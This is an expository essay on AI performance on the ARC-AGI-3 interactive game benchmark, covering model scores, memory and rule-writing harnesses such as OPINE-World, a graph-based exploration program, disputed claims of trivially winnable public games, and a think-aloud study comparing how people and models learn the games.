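When the foundation released the test, Claude Opus 4.6 had the best score on the hidden games, 0.50% under the revised scoring. Karten's *Continual Harness* reports that the best verified score at the end of June was 1.5%, by Claude Opus 4.8. In July, ARC Prize reported 30.16% for Claude Opus 5. In September, it reported two scores for GPT-6 Astra, 62.7% and 99.9%, in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*.

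The two scores for GPT-6 Astra come from different *harnesses*, the software that gives a language model memory, tools and a procedure for acting. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Leaderboard* describes both. The Standard harness carries forward only the notes the model saves. The Provider Adapter harness, which produced the higher score, also preserves the model's reasoning from earlier turns and condenses the conversation when it gets too long. It does this with OpenAI's own methods, so ARC Prize uses the Standard score to compare models from different companies.

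Astra could evidently find out how the games worked, but with the Standard harness it often lost what it had learned. *How Humans Learn Unfamiliar Worlds* (Liu, Warrier and colleagues, 2026) examined its runs on the 25 public games, of which it finished 12 with the Standard harness and all 25 with the Provider Adapter. With the Standard harness, it later abandoned a correct understanding of some mechanism in 55 of 221 cases. With the Provider Adapter it did so in 4 of 132, although its public records from those runs also contained less about what it understood. Barto describes trial and error as search combined with memory, and these results suggest that by September memory was the weaker of the two.

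The jump from 1.5% to 30.16% between two models must come largely from differences in how Anthropic trained them, because better memory can't explain it. The scores don't show what that training contained. A company could have its models practise on thousands of computer-generated puzzle games and reward them for winning, much as DeepMind trained Adaptive Agent. The models would then learn new games quickly because of slow trial and error during training. The foundation suspects that something like this happened with the two earlier tests in the series, in which a solver sees a few pairs of coloured grids and infers the rule that turns one into the other. While solving one of these puzzles, Gemini 3 used the standard code that assigns a number to each colour, although the prompt hadn't mentioned the test or the code. The hidden ARC-AGI-3 games have new mechanisms, so a model is unlikely to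 have memorised their solutions, but it could still have practised on similar games.

### A harness that writes down the rules

Independent researchers have built more elaborate harnesses and tested them on the public games. Liu and colleagues describe three of the most successful. VISTA, by Han, Hu and colleagues, stores what the model has seen so that it can look up past screens. Schema, by Zeng, Wang and colleagues, has the model write a program that simulates the game. Courtis, Li and Sanner (2026), in *OPINE-World*, combine such a program with notes in plain English and a record of which effects are still uncertain. Their system works in a loop:

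1. *Observe.* After each action, it receives the new screen and learns whether it has completed a level.
2. *Describe.* A program turns the screen into a list of objects with types, properties and relations. The system stores this step and updates its count of what each action does to each type of object.
3. *Check and repair.* It runs its current simulation of the game over every step it has stored. If the simulation predicts anything that didn't happen, the language model rewrites the code, using the failed predictions as test cases.
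4. *Choose.* If the simulation fits, a planner searches it for a sequence of actions that should win. If there isn't one, or if too much is still uncertain, the system chooses an experiment instead.
5. *Act.* It carries out the plan or the experiment, and stops early if something unexpected happens.

The system also has to guess what counts as winning. It writes its best guess as a true-or-false condition, such as "every tile matches the pattern", and plans to make the condition true. A plan based on a wrong guess is still useful, because if it fails, the system learns that one of the rules or goals it relied on is mistaken.

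The counts in the second step help the system to choose its experiments. Suppose it has clicked on grey tiles eight times, and the tile turned red four times and stayed grey four times. It estimates the probability of each effect as

q(effect) = (1 + times seen) / (number of possible effects + total observations)

which gives (1 + 4)/(2 + 8) = 0.5 for each. It then calculates the *entropy* of these probabilities, a measure of uncertainty that runs here from 0 to 1. With two equally likely effects, the entropy is 1. But the system assumes that the game contains no chance, so identical clicks on identical tiles should do the same thing. High entropy after eight clicks therefore means that the tiles, or the situations they are in, differ in some way that its description leaves out.

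The language model looks for the missing difference. Perhaps the four tiles that turned red were all next to a blue one. If the system splits the clicks on that basis, each group contains four identical results, the probabilities become 5/6 and 1/6, and the entropy in each group falls to 0.65. To decide what to test next, it gives each group a priority of

1 − (times the most common effect occurred) / (1 + total observations)

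The undivided group would get 1 − 4/9 = 0.56, whereas each of the new groups gets 1 − 4/5 = 0.2. An action that the system has tried only once gets 0.5, so it is worth repeating.

With this harness, Claude Opus 4.8 finished 20 of the 25 public games and scored 78.40%. Courtis and colleagues compare this with 1.5% for the model alone. The model's verified score on the hidden games is also 1.5%, and if they used that figure, part of the improvement is due to the public games being easier. Removing the record of uncertain effects lowered the score by 20.24 percentage points. This fits the results for EMPA, which also depended on well-chosen experiments.

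OPINE-World otherwise resembles EMPA, but it has less built in. It has to pick out the objects itself, and it writes its rules in Python instead of a language made for such games. Unlike EMPA, though, it has a language model that has learned about many games from human writing.

Both accounts of general intelligence describe part of this system. The language model acts like a heuristics generator when it writes a planner for the new game. But it learns the rules by trying things, and the planner finds solutions by simulating attempts.

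People also supplied each harness's procedure, so it is hard to tell how much of its success is due to them. The foundation hired researchers to build harnesses using three of the public games, then tested the harnesses on the rest. One from Duke University raised Claude Opus 4.6 from 0.0% to 97.1% on a variant of the game tr87 but left it at 0.0% on bp35. The foundation has also released a program that scores 100% on every public game by replaying human solutions, to show that a high score on those games can mean little. It keeps public-set scores off its official leaderboard. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI Community Leaderboard* lists them as self-reported, normally without verification.

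Some evidence suggests that writing code helps on hidden games too. ARC Prize (2026) awarded the first milestone prize in this year's competition to Tufa Labs for a small open-source language model that plays by writing and running short pieces of Python, one at a time.

### Exploring systematically without a language model

A program can also make progress in these games without inferring any rules. *Graph-Based Exploration for ARC-AGI-3 Interactive Reasoning Tasks* (Rudakov, Shock and Cowley, 2025) describes one built for a preview of the test that had six games and 52 levels. The program maps the game as it plays, with each different screen as a node and each action as an edge from one screen to another.

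A click game offers 4,096 possible clicks on every screen, far too many to try. The program therefore divides the screen into patches of a single colour and treats each patch as one thing to click. It sorts the patches into five groups according to how much they look like buttons, judging by size, shape and colour, and puts anything that looks like a status bar in the last group. Then it follows a fixed procedure:

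- If the current screen has an untried action in the top group, try one at random.
- If it doesn't, take the shortest known route to a screen that has one.
- If no such screen is within reach, allow the next group as well and start again.

The program never learns what an action does in general, so if clicking a red patch does nothing on one screen, it will still click that patch on the next. It also starts a new map at every level, so completing one level doesn't help with the next.

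Within a limit of 4,000 actions per game, this program completed 19 levels, while random play completed nine. A system built around GPT-4.1, a language model from 2025, completed five levels on the three private games, where random play completed six. When runs lasted eight hours and allowed up to 96,000 actions per game, the program completed a median of 30 of the 52 levels. It got stuck from the sixth level of ft09 and the third level of ls20 because there were too many possible screens. It would also fail in a game with chance events or hidden information, because the same action on the same screen could then lead to different results.

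The preview competition shows the cost of playing this way. A bug held Rudakov and colleagues' entry to 12 levels on the private games.

| Entry | Method | Levels completed | Actions | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| StochasticGoose | Neural network that learns which actions change the screen | 18 | 255,964 | 12.58% |
| Fluxonian | Language model that writes code | 5 | 11,890 | 8.04% |
| Rudakov and colleagues | Map of screens and actions | 12 | 278,158 | 3.64% |

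According to these ARC Prize figures, the language model scored more than twice as high as the mapping program but completed fewer than half as many levels. ARC Prize ranked the preview entries by levels completed, so the mapping program came third, ahead of a system that tried to work out the rules. Ranking by score would have reversed their order. The comparison is out of date as a measure of language models, which were much worse at these games in 2025.

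Even this program doesn't rely on trial and error alone. Its designers gave it the heuristic that things that look like buttons are worth clicking first, which helped most in games where that was true. The rule "do something near an object that can move" played a similar role in Virtual Tools.

### Whether the public games need intelligence at all

ARC Prize admitted in 2025 that some of the preview games were "too friendly to random search". For the full test, it ran random players for up to a million steps to check that they couldn't beat any level after the tutorial. It also aimed for levels that a random player would solve less than once in 10,000 tries. Tutorial levels can be easier, and a random player has a 1 in 355 chance of solving the first level of ls20.

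*Explore Before You Solve* (Liew, 2026) claims that these precautions failed and that unintelligent strategies can win all 25 public games. It reports that ten can be won with a single action, taken without looking at the screen, and most of the others by repeating one action enough times. If this is right, high scores on the public games wouldn't show that a system had explored or understood anything.

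Liew's evidence is weak, however. He found that in 18 of the 25 games, a click without coordinates causes an error that the game software reports as a win. He doesn't count these wins as legitimate, but the same error may explain many of the wins he does count. Each game has at least six levels, so nobody could finish one properly with a single action. In four early runs of ft09, the software logged an error immediately before reporting the win. Liew also had a random player take 200 actions in every game, and it won none of them, which is hard to believe if ten of the games can be won with one blind action. He reports winning g50t by pressing one key 130 times, but the game has seven levels and only three of 14 people finished it.

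Liew is still right that only the hidden games are a real test, because the public games are easier and designers can study them. The foundation draws the same conclusion. The results for VISTA, Schema and OPINE-World are therefore better evidence of how such systems learn than of how well they would do in games their designers had never seen.

### What people say while they play

A list of moves doesn't show why a player made them. Someone who pushes the same block five times could be running an experiment, carrying out a plan or acting on a mistaken belief. Liu and colleagues therefore asked people to think aloud while they played the 25 public games, and compared the recordings with 250 published runs by language models. The model played directly in 100 of these runs and used VISTA, Schema, OPINE-World or the Provider Adapter in the other 150.

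The human data consist of 144 completed games by 64 people, with 136,876 actions in all, or about 950 per game. The researchers told participants that they cared about how detailed the explanations were, "not how quickly you finish", so the action counts don't measure how efficiently people can play. They also left out every game that a person failed to complete, so the study can't show how people who failed differed from those who succeeded.

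Two of the researchers examined the code of the games and listed 354 mechanisms, such as "clicking a green support removes it". For each run, they then identified when a mechanism first took effect and when the player first showed that they understood it. They used the model GPT-5.6 Sol to judge when players understood something and what their actions were for, and checked samples by hand. Of 100 judgments about understanding, 97 were correct, as were all 30 about the purpose of actions. (GPT-5.6 Sol was also one of the models under study, which isn't ideal.)

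The table gives the main results. Its last column covers the runs with VISTA, Schema and OPINE-World. Every row of that column except the first includes only the 119 runs that finished the game.

| | People | Models with harnesses |
|---|---|---|
| Mechanisms recognised before they first took effect | 4.0% | 7.3–11.3% |
| Information-seeking actions: exploring without a hypothesis | 40.6% | 10.7% |
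| Information-seeking actions: testing a hypothesis | 49.2% | 49.0% |
| Information-seeking actions: investigating a surprise | 9.8% | 4.8% |
| Information-seeking actions: a combination of these | 0.1% | 35.5% |
| Wrong conclusions later corrected | 11 of 15 | 451 of 593 |
| Failed plans later recovered from | 916 of 1,002 | 728 of 822 |

In 96% of cases, people understood a mechanism only when it took effect or later. Sometimes they worked it out earlier. One player of tu93, for example, identified a green spot as the goal by the 14th action and reached it after the 23rd. That people usually understood mechanisms so late is only weak evidence against a heuristics generator, because the games hide the structure that such a generator needs.

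The models' higher rates may reflect broader knowledge of games, or just their habit of writing down every guess. Both groups compared things in the game to knowledge from outside it, humans in about a quarter of their runs and models in 22%. One person took an object for a teleport pipe from the Mario games and dropped the idea when it didn't work. A model with VISTA compared the game lf52 to peg solitaire, and one with Schema compared ft09 to Lights Out, a puzzle in which pressing one light also switches its neighbours.

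About half of the information-seeking actions in both groups tested a specific hypothesis. For example, a player of sc25 suspected that drawing a yellow pattern would teleport the character, drew it, and checked where the character ended up. This is still trial and error in Barto's sense, but unlike Thorndike's cats, the player had already narrowed thousands of possible actions down to one worth trying.

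People seem much more willing than models to explore without a hypothesis. For example, a player of lf52 who didn't know what some purple objects were clicked on them, then tried jumping a green object across them. The difference may be smaller than it looks, because more than a third of the models' information-seeking actions fell into the combined category, which could include a good deal of open exploration.

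Players who could turn known rules directly into a good plan should waste few actions once they understood a level. After recognising all of a level's main mechanisms, people took another 95 actions on average to complete it, and models with harnesses took 49. These figures are hard to interpret, because a level may need a long route and people weren't trying to be quick. The average for people also covers only 228 of the 1,057 levels they completed, because the recordings don't show full understanding in the rest.

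People made about seven failed plans per completed game, nearly the same number as the models. In the game lp85, one player planned to put an orange object in place first and a yellow one second, but moving the yellow object also moved the orange one. The player then worked out an order that placed both. People recovered from over 90% of such failures, though the study kept only successful runs, so this figure was bound to be high. People therefore used practice in the game to correct their plans as well as to learn the rules.

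The largest difference between people and models was in how many wrong conclusions they reached. People reached 15 in 144 games, and models reached 593 in 119 games. Models put more of their beliefs into writing, where researchers can check them, so the true difference is probably much smaller. People's beliefs were also less precise. Players described some mechanism only roughly in half of the human runs, compared with 14% of the models' runs. One player of tu93 noticed that an enemy was following their path and led it on a detour, without working out how far behind it stayed. In the same game, OPINE-World recorded the five rows that an enemy patrolled and the eight moves it took to return. The player's rule of thumb had fewer details to get wrong and was enough to finish the game.
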